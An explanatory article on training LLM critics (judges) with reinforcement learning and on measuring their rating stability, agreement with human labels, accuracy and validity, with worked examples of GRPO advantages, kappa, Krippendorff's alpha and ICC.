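# Training AI Critics for Stable Ratings and Agreement with Human Labels

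## What is an RL-trained critic, and what can its ratings be checked against?

An RL-trained critic is a large language model (LLM) that rates, compares or criticises the outputs of other models, and was trained to do so at least partly through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts a task many times, a rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. Researchers more often call such a critic an "LLM judge", or a "verifier" when it checks mathematics. The model whose outputs the critic rates is called the policy, RL's general word for a model that acts. Researchers may use the critic's ratings to train the policy.

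The first critics were strong general models that researchers prompted to grade answers, without any special training. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers then fine-tuned critics on example judgments, later trained them on pairs of better and worse judgments, and more recently turned to RL. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes RL with a reward for the correct final verdict as the dominant way to train a critic.

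### What a critic reads and writes

A critic reads a task, one or more answers to it, and usually instructions about what makes an answer good. It then writes its reasoning, called the rationale, and ends with a verdict. In some uses the rationale matters more than the verdict, because a person or another model will use it to fix the answer.

Verdicts come in two main formats, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates with sample prompts. In pointwise scoring, the critic sees one answer and grades it, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers and names the better one. In both formats, the prompt can include a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the critic's own knowledge may be unreliable. Some critics combine the formats. The critic in *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) scores each of two answers from 1 to 10, and the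 answer with the higher score wins.

A teacher grading homework needs an absolute score rather than a comparison. But separate scores are less useful for picking the best answer, because good answers tend to get the same score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that coarse scores tied in 67% of comparisons between answers to the same prompt. When the critic chose between two answers, scoring them separately captured 21.1% of the improvement that perfect choice would give over random choice, while asking directly which was better captured 61.2%.

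Mathematical proof is a good running example. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a critic to grade proofs. The critic reads a problem, a proof and a grading rubric, lists the flaws it finds in the proof, and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap.

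Suppose a policy tries to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. It writes both numbers as 2k + 1, adds them to get 4k + 2, and concludes that the sum is even because it is twice 2k + 1. The claim is true and the algebra is correct, but the proof uses the same k for both numbers. It therefore covers only adding an odd number to itself, as in 3 + 3, and does not cover 3 + 5. The proof would probably get a 0 on DeepSeek's rubric, though a lenient grader might treat the error as a slip of notation and give it 0.5.

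### What critics are for

People use critics to evaluate models, to supply rewards for training them, and to choose among several answers to one question. DeepSeek's project used its critic in all three ways. The critic's score was the reward for training a second model to write proofs. To evaluate that model on in-house problems, Shao and colleagues took a majority vote over eight of the critic's analyses of each proof. The final model was trained both to write proofs and to grade them. On the hardest competition problems, it started with 64 candidate proofs per problem, graded each one 64 times, and kept the highest-scoring ones for further work. Human experts then marked the best proofs and gave those for the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, 118 out of 120 points.

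A critic's mistake does more harm in some of these uses than in others. If the critic overrates our odd-numbers proof in an evaluation, a published score comes out slightly too high, but if it does so while supplying rewards, the policy learns to write more proofs of that kind.

### The other meaning of "critic"

In RL, "critic" meant something else long before language models graded anything. In "actor-critic" methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind most early training on human feedback, the critic is a second network, which Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, also calls the value function. It predicts how much reward the policy is likely to earn and writes no rationale. The training software compares each attempt with this prediction to tell whether it did better or worse than expected. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains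 that a model that supplies rewards estimates how good a whole answer is, while a value function estimates, at each point in an unfinished answer, how much reward is still to come.

Confusingly, the algorithm that trains most critics in the judging sense is described as "critic-free", meaning that it has no value function.

### How training works, step by step

That algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. During this stage the critic is itself the model in training. One round goes like this:

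1. The software shows the critic one item, such as the odd-numbers proof, and has it write several separate judgments. Sampling involves chance, so the judgments differ. The critics in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) wrote eight per item.
2. A rule compares each verdict with the gold label, the reference rating for that item, and assigns a reward. The simplest rule gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else; more elaborate ones give partial credit.
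3. The software works out how each judgment did relative to the others in its group. The result is the judgment's advantage.
4. It adjusts the critic so that judgments with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

For a group of G judgments with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of judgment i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

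$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the gold label for our proof is 0 and the critic writes four judgments, with scores of 0, 1, 0.5 and 0. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. To keep the change small, a cap stops any one update from pushing a word's probability much further once it has moved by about 20%, and a penalty usually discourages the critic from drifting far from its starting model.

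Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes a large weight in training. If only one judgment in a group of eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets about −0.38. Lambert points out that this gives more weight to items where nearly all the attempts agree. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, but the critic then learns less from hard items it only occasionally gets right.

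When every judgment in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the critic doesn't change. That is fine if the judgments are all correct, but if the critic always gives our proof a 1 and the 1 is wrong, training on that proof won't correct it. GRPO can only fix mistakes that the critic sometimes avoids, so it depends on some inconsistency in the critic's verdicts.

The reward also gives every word of the reasoning the same credit, and only the final verdict determines how much, as Hong and colleagues stress. A judgment that gave our proof a 0 because of an imaginary algebra mistake gets the same boost as one that noticed the repeated k.

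### Four ways to check a rating

Social scientists had to check raters long before language models existed, because content analysis relies on people ("coders") to sort texts into categories. VIVA's *Reliability in unobtrusive research*, a textbook chapter, lists stability, reproducibility and accuracy as standards for coders. All three also apply to critics, though reproducibility is more commonly called agreement. A fourth standard, validity, is whether the rating measures the right thing.

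Imagine that a critic has given the odd-numbers proof a 1.

Stability is how little the rating changes when the critic rates the same item again, or rates it after a change that should not matter. For example, one could run the critic ten more times on the proof, or rename k to j throughout. If the score is 1 each time, the rating is stable but still wrong, and rerunning the critic will not reveal the error.

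Agreement is how closely the critic's rating matches other raters' ratings. If the critic gives the proof a 1 and two mathematicians give it 0 and 0.5, the disagreement is a warning sign. But if both mathematicians had rushed and given it a 1, agreement would have been perfect, so agreement alone doesn't show that a rating is correct.

Accuracy is how often the critic's verdicts match the true answer, when there is one that does not depend on the raters. That is partly the case here, because the argument does not cover 3 + 5, whatever the raters think. But whether the gap deserves a 0 or a 0.5 is a convention of the rubric, so on that question we can check only agreement. Hong and colleagues draw a similar distinction between whole tasks. In objective tasks, such as mathematics and coding, the deciding criterion is clear and the critic's job is to apply it rigorously. In subjective tasks,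 such as judging which chat reply is more helpful, the verdict can depend on which criteria the critic picks and how it weighs them.

Validity is whether the ratings measure the intended quality, here rigour. The critic may have given a 1 because the proof is tidy and reaches a true conclusion. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets two conditions that help to check this. The verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality in question, and it must change when a minimal edit does. Renaming k to j should not change the score. Changing the second number to 2m + 1, and the sum to match, repairs the proof, so the score should go up. A critic that gives both versions a 1 is right about the repaired proof, but it is not measuring rigour.

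Critics can do well on one condition and poorly on the other. Those that passed a high threshold for keeping their ratings stable averaged 0.945 on that condition but only 0.319 on changing their ratings when they should. Stability is therefore weak evidence of validity, since a critic that ignores most of what it reads will also be very stable.

Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, ranks agreement between coders as stronger evidence than one coder's stability, and accuracy as stronger than either. But he adds that trusted standards for measuring accuracy are rarely available, and that where one exists there is little point in coding the data, except to test a small sample. The same problem applies to critics, since nobody would need one if the true verdict were known for every answer. Developers train critics on items where somebody has supplied a verdict and hope that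 the skill carries over to the rest.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) groups accuracy and agreement under "judgment validity". Chen and colleagues use "reliability" for judgments that are both consistent and accurate whichever answer comes first. Many papers report "accuracy" on human preference data when they are measuring agreement with a gold label.

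### Where gold labels come from

A gold label is the reference rating or preference that people score a critic against, and its quality varies a lot. The cheapest human label is one person's opinion. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, has collected many such opinions.

Several annotators can rate the same item, with the majority's choice becoming the gold label. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of how well models respect the norms of research integrity, three people independently labelled 997 responses and were unanimous on 88.3%. For the rest, the gold label doesn't show that the annotators disagreed, and a critic that sided with the dissenter would count as wrong. Numerical scores can be averaged instead, but the mean can also hide disagreement. If three graders give our proof 0, 0.5 and 1, there is no majority, and the mean of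 0.5 makes it look as if the graders agreed on a minor error.

Developers pay experts to label difficult material. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) pools the labels of five experts. Its critics matched the pooled label on 92% of yes-or-no validity checks but on only 66.7% of scores on a five-level scale. The experts differed from one another about as much as the critics differed from them. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had annotators with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, because the first error in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it.

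The label can also come from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues trained their critics on JudgeLM, a dataset whose gold labels are GPT-4's ratings. Their larger critic agreed with GPT-4's labels on 83.7% of JudgeLM's test items, and with human labels on 78.3% of the items in another dataset, PandaLM. The two datasets also contain different questions, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone.

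Many projects combine human and machine labels. Kong and colleagues had about 2,000 expert annotations, mostly of flawed proofs, and worried that their critic would learn to reject everything. So they had models repair some of the proofs using the experts' corrections, and kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models such as GPT-5.5 judged correct. More than a third of the training labels therefore depended on a model's judgment.

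DeepSeek used no human labels in the last two rounds of training. Its critic analysed each new proof many times, and further model-written checks tested the problems it reported. The gold label was the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. Shao and colleagues report that these labels aligned well with expert judgment. But the critic was learning to match labels built largely from its own repeated verdicts, which makes agreement hard to distinguish from stability.

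People want a critic to be accurate where a true answer exists and valid everywhere, but agreement and stability are easier to turn into rewards. An agreement reward increases as the critic's verdict gets closer to the gold label, so any flaw in the label is also a flaw in the reward. A stability reward increases as the critic's verdicts on the same item match each other. It needs no labels, and a critic that always gave our proof a 1 would receive the full reward. Which of these four properties should training reward, and when does rewarding one improve the others?

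## What does rating stability measure?

The easiest way to check a critic's stability is to run it again on the same answer. Other checks swap the order of two answers, reword the instructions, ask for a score instead of a choice, or look for contradictions across a set of choices. These checks detect different faults, so a critic can pass one and fail another.

### Repeated calls

A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks a next word other than the most likely one. Because the model samples its words this way, any single rating depends partly on chance.

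In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each over the same items and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. On SummaC, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their source articles, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the critic picks the better of two chatbot conversations or calls a tie, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 for the same models. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of the MT-Bench cases.

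Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found far more stability. They tested 12 models with three prompts each, running every combination five times over 534 items, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.54%. But they set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely word every time, and they asked only yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer was harmful. Gemma2 9B, a small model, was more stable than GPT-4o, the most accurate model they tested.

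Rating stability also depends on how close the answers are in quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose 29 pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and had two small OpenAI models compare each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority, but this rate varied between pairs. About three in ten pairs had no dissenting verdicts, while another 28% had dissent rates above 20%. Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so some of the dissent comes from answer order.

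All these figures count verdicts only. Two identical verdicts can rest on different reasoning.

### Order, wording and format

If a critic prefers whichever answer comes first, its verdict depends on position rather than content. Repeating the same prompt will never reveal this bias, because a critic that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 models, reports alphas above 0.95 alongside severe position bias in the same model.

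*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test of whether critics give consistent verdicts when the order of two answers is swapped. Thirteen models compared all 15 pairs of six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders, for a total of 19,500 verdicts per model. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from one model, as they would if the critic were supplying rewards in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most stable critic, was inconsistent on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. GPT-5-Chat went from 14.3% to 43.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 22.1% to 57.3%. Each critic judged each pair only once in each order, so these figures mix position bias with ordinary noise.

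Rewording the instructions tests whether the verdict depends on the developer's choice of wording. Yagubyan rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases, though this test had only ten questions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) recommends varying the phrasing because repeating one prompt measures only the randomness of sampling.

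Another way to test stability is to alter the answer itself. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released software that changes an answer's layout, paraphrases it, or makes it longer or shorter, then checks whether the critic still gives the expected score. It also rewrites answers so that the correct label flips, to check that the critic notices. They tested four models on four benchmarks, and none was reliable throughout. They concluded that layout changes reduce reliability more than paraphrasing does. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the critics gave the expected score 35% to 53% of the time after layout changes and 60% of the time after paraphrasing. But they gave it only 37.5% of the time on exact copies, so the layout changes may not have caused the errors, and each of these tests had only about ten essays.

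A critic's scores can also conflict with its direct comparisons, as when it scores one answer higher but then chooses the other. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) found such conflicts in 23.32% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, including cases where the critic gave equal scores but picked a winner. It attributes most of the conflicts to coarse scales, on which two answers of different quality can both get a 4 out of 5. This kind of instability may therefore come from the scale rather than the critic's judgment. Forcing a choice can also cause conflicts. In Yagubyan's study, models scored the two answers within 0.4 points of each other on average, on a ten-point scale, yet often picked a clear winner when they had to choose. On SAGE, GPT-5-Chat's scores and choices matched for 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones.

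### Transitivity

A critic that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If it doesn't, no ranking of the answers fits its verdicts, which suggests that it isn't judging them all by the same standard. Feng and colleagues call this "situational preference". When they had critics write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, order inconsistency fell by 16.1% and contradictions across the whole set fell by 11.0%.

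SAGE counts these contradictions as the smallest number of verdicts that must change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. On the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed 4.1 changes per question, out of 30. Most of these changes are due to order inconsistency. A quarter of the 15 pairs, or 3.75, are inconsistent, and each needs at least one change, which leaves only about 0.3 changes for cycles. The measure therefore adds little to the simpler test of order consistency.

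Wang and colleagues found at least one violation in 15.22% of sets of five answers with Llama-3.1-70B as the critic. Most violations involved ties, where the critic called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but did not call A and C equal. This pattern isn't necessarily a mistake, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

### How stability relates to accuracy

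A simple model shows how much stability can tell us about accuracy. Suppose a critic scores many answers, and each score X is the sum of three parts:

$$X = T + B + E$$

T is the answer's true quality. B is the error the critic repeats every time it rates that answer, such as a bonus for a confident tone. E is noise that differs on every run. We assume the three are uncorrelated across answers, so their variances add up to the variance of X.

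Now let the critic rate every answer twice. The two ratings share T and B but not E, so their covariance is Var(T) + Var(B). Dividing by the total variance gives the correlation between the two ratings, which is the critic's reliability:

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(B)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(B) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

Persistent error raises reliability just as much as true quality does. The correlation with true quality is different, because X and T have only T in common:

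$$\operatorname{corr}(X, T) = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}} \le \sqrt{R}$$

This limit is called the attenuation bound. A critic with a reliability of 0.5 can have a correlation of at most 0.71 with true quality. At a reliability of 0.9, the maximum is 0.95, which a critic could reach only if it had no persistent error.

Here are two critics with the same total variance:

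| | Var(T) | Var(B) | Var(E) | Reliability | Correlation with T, one rating | Correlation with T, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Critic 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The two critics are equally accurate on a single rating, though critic 1 looks much better on a repeat test. Averaging ten ratings divides Var(E) by ten. Critic 1's total variance falls only from 10 to 9.1, so its correlation barely rises, while critic 2's total variance falls from 10 to 5.5. With unlimited repeats, the correlation would reach 0.67 for critic 1 and 0.89 for critic 2. Someone choosing on stability alone would pick critic 1, which is the wrong choice if they can collect more than one rating per answer.

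Real critics gain from averaging. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests on SummaC, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy against the human labels from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. Switching off sampling makes a critic perfectly repeatable, but it left all three slightly less accurate than an ordinary single run. In the model's terms, switching off sampling fixes one output, and any error in that output becomes part of B instead of being averaged away.

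Yagubyan estimated that it takes 11 votes on average for a majority to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability. That many votes can identify the critic's usual rating, but they don't show whether the rating is correct.

TrustJudge, Wang and colleagues' method, gets a similar effect without repeats. It averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the critic gives each one, and for comparisons it adds up the probabilities from both orders. For Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts between scores and choices fell from 23.32% to 14.89%, and sets of five with a transitivity violation fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. Accuracy, the share of comparisons that matched the human-checked answer, rose from 80.42% to 81.61%. Stability therefore improved much more than accuracy, and some of the accuracy gain may come from breaking ties, since a tie counts as wrong when the human-checked answer is not a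 tie.

### What counts as noise

Whether an effect counts as B or E depends on what the tester varies. If the prompt never changes, the effect of its wording returns every time and belongs to B. If the tester uses several wordings, the same effect becomes noise in E, and averaging can reduce it. Statisticians call this approach generalizability theory. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that the theory splits error into separate sources, such as raters and occasions, while classical test theory uses a single error term.

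The kind of error matters because different errors need different remedies. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks that compare whole systems. If a critic favours one system's style, the bias recurs on every question, so adding questions doesn't remove it. Only adding critics helps, and only to the extent that their biases differ.

Reliability also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If critic 2 rated more similar answers, with Var(T) at 1 instead of 4, its reliability would fall from 0.5 to 0.29, even though its errors were as large as before. Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20, a related statistic that measures consistency across the items of a checklist, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. This dependence on the answers makes fixed thresholds a problem. *Diagnosing the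 Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) requires a reliability above 0.7 before anyone compares a critic with humans, and treats a low value as a sign that the model is fundamentally unfit to judge. Zhu rightly objects that the value depends partly on which answers the critic scored.

A critic that gives every answer the same score passes every stability test but is useless. It would even get a perfect result on SAGE by calling every pair a tie. It doesn't fit the T + B + E model because B cancels T exactly, so its error is not independent of quality. Its exact repeat rate is 100%, but its reliability is undefined because its ratings have no variance. It is the extreme case of a critic that ignores irrelevant edits but misses relevant ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* includes a short proof that the ability to ignore irrelevant edits and the ability to detect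 relevant ones do not limit each other.

### Stable critics that disagree with people

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured rating stability and agreement with human scores in the same critics. GPT-2, a small model, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions. Nine people scored each response from 0 to 100, and two critics each scored it three times on the same scale. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. LLaMA's correlation with the average human score was only 0.275, while Qwen's was slightly higher, at 0.340, even though its ratings were less stable.

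Squaring those correlations shows that the human scores account for about 8% and 12% of the variation in the critics' scores. If we take the human average as the truth, nearly all the rest is persistent error, since noise accounts for almost none. The two critics correlated with each other at 0.531, more strongly than either did with the humans. They probably share some errors, which averaging their scores would not remove.

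The study clearly shows that ratings can be stable without being accurate, but it is a poor guide to how large that gap is today. The critics were small models from 2024, and GPT-2 is much older and weaker than any model people now evaluate. Tiwari doesn't report the temperature, which could account for much of the repeatability. The nine people also agreed with each other unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967. On MT-Bench, by contrast, Haldar and Hockenmaier found an alpha of only 0.478 between human raters.

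*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found a similar pattern with stronger critics. Twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese exam essays three times, from 0 to 1000. Differences between repeats made up 7.8% of the variance in scores, and between 38% and 100% of that came from the temperature setting. Differences in the models' overall severity made up 16.7%, and disagreements about particular essays made up another 14.3%. Most of the remaining variance came from the models agreeing that some essays were better than others.

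If what the models agreed on were true quality, these figures imply that a typical model's three-run average would correlate with true quality at about 0.88. But the models' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Noise in the human scores explains part of the gap, and errors that all the models share probably explain some of the rest.

Correlation does not measure severity, because adding the same number to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Two of Sunkavalli's models had correlations in that same narrow band, but their scores differed by 219 points on average. Severity can also change between versions of a model, as when scores dropped by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. If a school switched versions mid-year, its students would appear to get worse, and repeated calls to either version would not reveal that the severity had changed.

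### When stability is a good sign

The reasons for measuring stability anyway are mostly practical, since it needs no labels and costs little. Feng and colleagues estimate that a full SAGE run costs under $7 with an inexpensive model, while having people make the same comparisons costs roughly $82,000.

Stability also seems to track accuracy. Across the 13 models tested, the rank correlation between inconsistency on SAGE and error rate was about 0.8 on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing, and almost 0.9 on RewardBench 2. If a critic prefers A in one order and B in the other, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, so contradictions set a minimum on the number of errors. They don't set a maximum, because a critic that ranked answers purely by length would never contradict itself but could still be wrong often.

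Human labels can also be inconsistent. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 of the questions, and the verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Different students judged each order, so these figures measure how often people disagree with each other, not how often one person changes their mind. The rate for hard pairs is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the two are not directly comparable because the model's rate measures its disagreement with itself.

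The T + B + E model helps to explain when the link with accuracy should hold. The correlation with true quality splits into two factors:

$$\operatorname{corr}(X, T) = \sqrt{R} \times \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(B)}}$$

The first factor is stability. The second depends on how much of the critic's stable opinion is about quality. Stability will predict accuracy across a group of critics if the second factor is similar for all of them or improves along with the first. The two factors plausibly improve together when the critics range from weak to strong, because more capable models tend to be both steadier and more often right. SAGE's critics ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so one would expect a high correlation. Haldar and Hockenmaier's three models also ranked in the same order on stability and accuracy.

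Stability should stop predicting agreement with human labels when something changes stability without changing the critic's ability to judge. Lowering the temperature does this, and training that rewards stability directly might too. Stability should also be a weak predictor among critics of similar ability, such as Tiwari's two critics, because differences in bias can outweigh differences in noise.

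Training for agreement doesn't guarantee stability either. Feng and colleagues ran SAGE on the JudgeLRM critics, which Chen and colleagues had trained by RL to match GPT-4's ratings. On SAGE's hard version, the 7-billion-parameter critic was inconsistent on 64.3% of pairs, down from 81.5% for the model it started from. For the 3-billion-parameter critic, inconsistency rose from 68.7% to 75.7%. Feng and colleagues suspect that critic picked up biases from its training labels.

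## How is agreement between raters calculated, and what can the numbers hide?

Unlike stability, which compares a critic with itself, agreement compares it with other raters, usually people. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is hard to interpret by itself because raters would agree on some items by chance, even without reading them. For example, two people who each pass a random half of a pile of proofs will agree on about half of them.

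### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, compares the observed agreement p_o with p_e, the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Multiplying the rates at which the two raters use each category, then adding up the products, gives p_e. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance.

Suppose a human and a critic each mark 100 proofs as pass or fail. Here are two possible results:

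| | Both pass | Only human passes | Only critic passes | Both fail | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Lopsided set | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

In the balanced set, each rater passes half of the proofs, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. In the lopsided set, each rater passes 90%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The raters could therefore exceed chance by at most 18 percentage points, and they exceeded it by 8.

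The same thing happens with real ratings. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people looked for errors in records of AI agents' work. They agreed on 86.8% of decisions, with a kappa of only 0.472. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a critic and six people judged whether responses broke particular rules. They agreed 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 75% for *AlphaDiana* and 54% for *EUDAIMONIA*.

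Researchers have disputed whether this is a flaw in kappa since at least 1990, when Feinstein and Cicchetti described high agreement with low kappa as a paradox. The raters disagreed about ten proofs in each of our sets, so it seems odd to call their agreement good in one and mediocre in the other. Like reliability, kappa depends on the mix of items. If a critic correctly recognises 90% of good proofs and 90% of bad ones, its kappa against the true labels is 0.80 when half of the proofs are good, but 0.59 when nine in ten are. The critic is equally accurate in both cases, so comparing kappas from different datasets can mislead.

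The lower kappa is still informative, because the critic caught only five of the ten proofs the human failed in the lopsided set, compared with 45 of 50 in the balanced set. A critic that passed every proof without reading it would also reach 90% agreement on the lopsided set, but its kappa would be 0. For this reason, *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends reporting kappa alongside accuracy and the full table of counts. That seems right. Kappa is not a fixed property of the critic, which is a reason to publish the four counts with it rather than drop it.

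The counts also show whether a critic is lenient or strict, which kappa doesn't. Suppose the human and the critic both pass 50 proofs and both fail 30, and the critic passes the other 20 but the human fails them. Kappa is 0.60, and it would still be 0.60 if the critic had failed those 20 and the human had passed them.

### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On DeepSeek's proof rubric, a critic that gives 1 when the human gives 0 loses no more than one that gives 0.5. Quadratic weighted kappa fixes this by giving larger gaps more weight:

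$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2}$$

K is the number of levels on the scale. O_ij is the share of items that the human puts at level i and the critic at level j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. Because the weights are squared, a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. Some developers also use weighted kappa as a training reward.

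Krippendorff's alpha, which we met in the stability tests, compares two averages:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings picked from the whole pool, regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. Any mismatch can count as 1 for unordered categories, while numerical scores usually use the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits crowdsourced labels, where each person rates a different batch. Fleiss' kappa also handles several raters, but only for unordered categories. The two give almost identical values on yes-or-no verdicts, and Rao and Callison-Burch advise reporting only one.

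The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It splits the variance of the scores into differences between items (σ²_I), differences in severity between raters (σ²_R) and everything else (σ²_E). It has two main versions:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_E^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

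The consistency version of the intraclass correlation leaves out differences in severity, so one rater can score far more generously than the other without lowering the coefficient. Those differences do lower the absolute-agreement version.

Suppose a human gives four essays 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a critic gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The critic is always two points too generous. Here is what each statistic makes of it:

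| Statistic | Best suited to | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories, as a first look | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories | −0.23 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered levels | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | Any number of raters, missing ratings | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Numerical scores, when the level matters | 0.77 |
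| ICC, consistency | Numerical scores, when only differences between items matter | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely scores rise and fall together | 1.00 |

Correlation does not detect the problem at all. This is harmless if the critic only has to pick the best of several essays, because it ranks them correctly, but serious if an essay needs a 6 to pass, because the critic would pass one that the human failed.

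One way to deal with this is to report several statistics that miss different kinds of error. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports Kendall's tau (a rank correlation), the consistency ICC and the mean squared error. Our generous critic would have a perfect tau and consistency ICC, but a mean squared error of 4.

Adding more statistics doesn't always help, though. Rao and Callison-Burch show that on pass-or-fail verdicts, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation are all the same number, so a paper that lists all five gives no more evidence than if it listed one. Kappa does add information, because it equals the correlation when the critic and the human pass the same share of items and is closer to zero when they don't. For the lenient critic with 20 extra passes, the correlation is 0.65 and kappa is 0.60.

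### One rater or the average of several

Papers can report reliability for a single rater or for the average of k raters. If the raters make independent errors and are equally severe, the Spearman-Brown formula connects the two:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

If single raters have a reliability of 0.5, the average of nine has a reliability of 0.9, although each rater is still just as noisy. For Tiwari's nine human raters, the Spearman-Brown formula turns the average correlation of 0.967 into 0.996, which is also the ICC Tiwari reports for their combined score. The gain is small because the raters already agreed closely. With noisier raters, a paper that reports only the reliability of the average could make each rater look far more reliable than they are.

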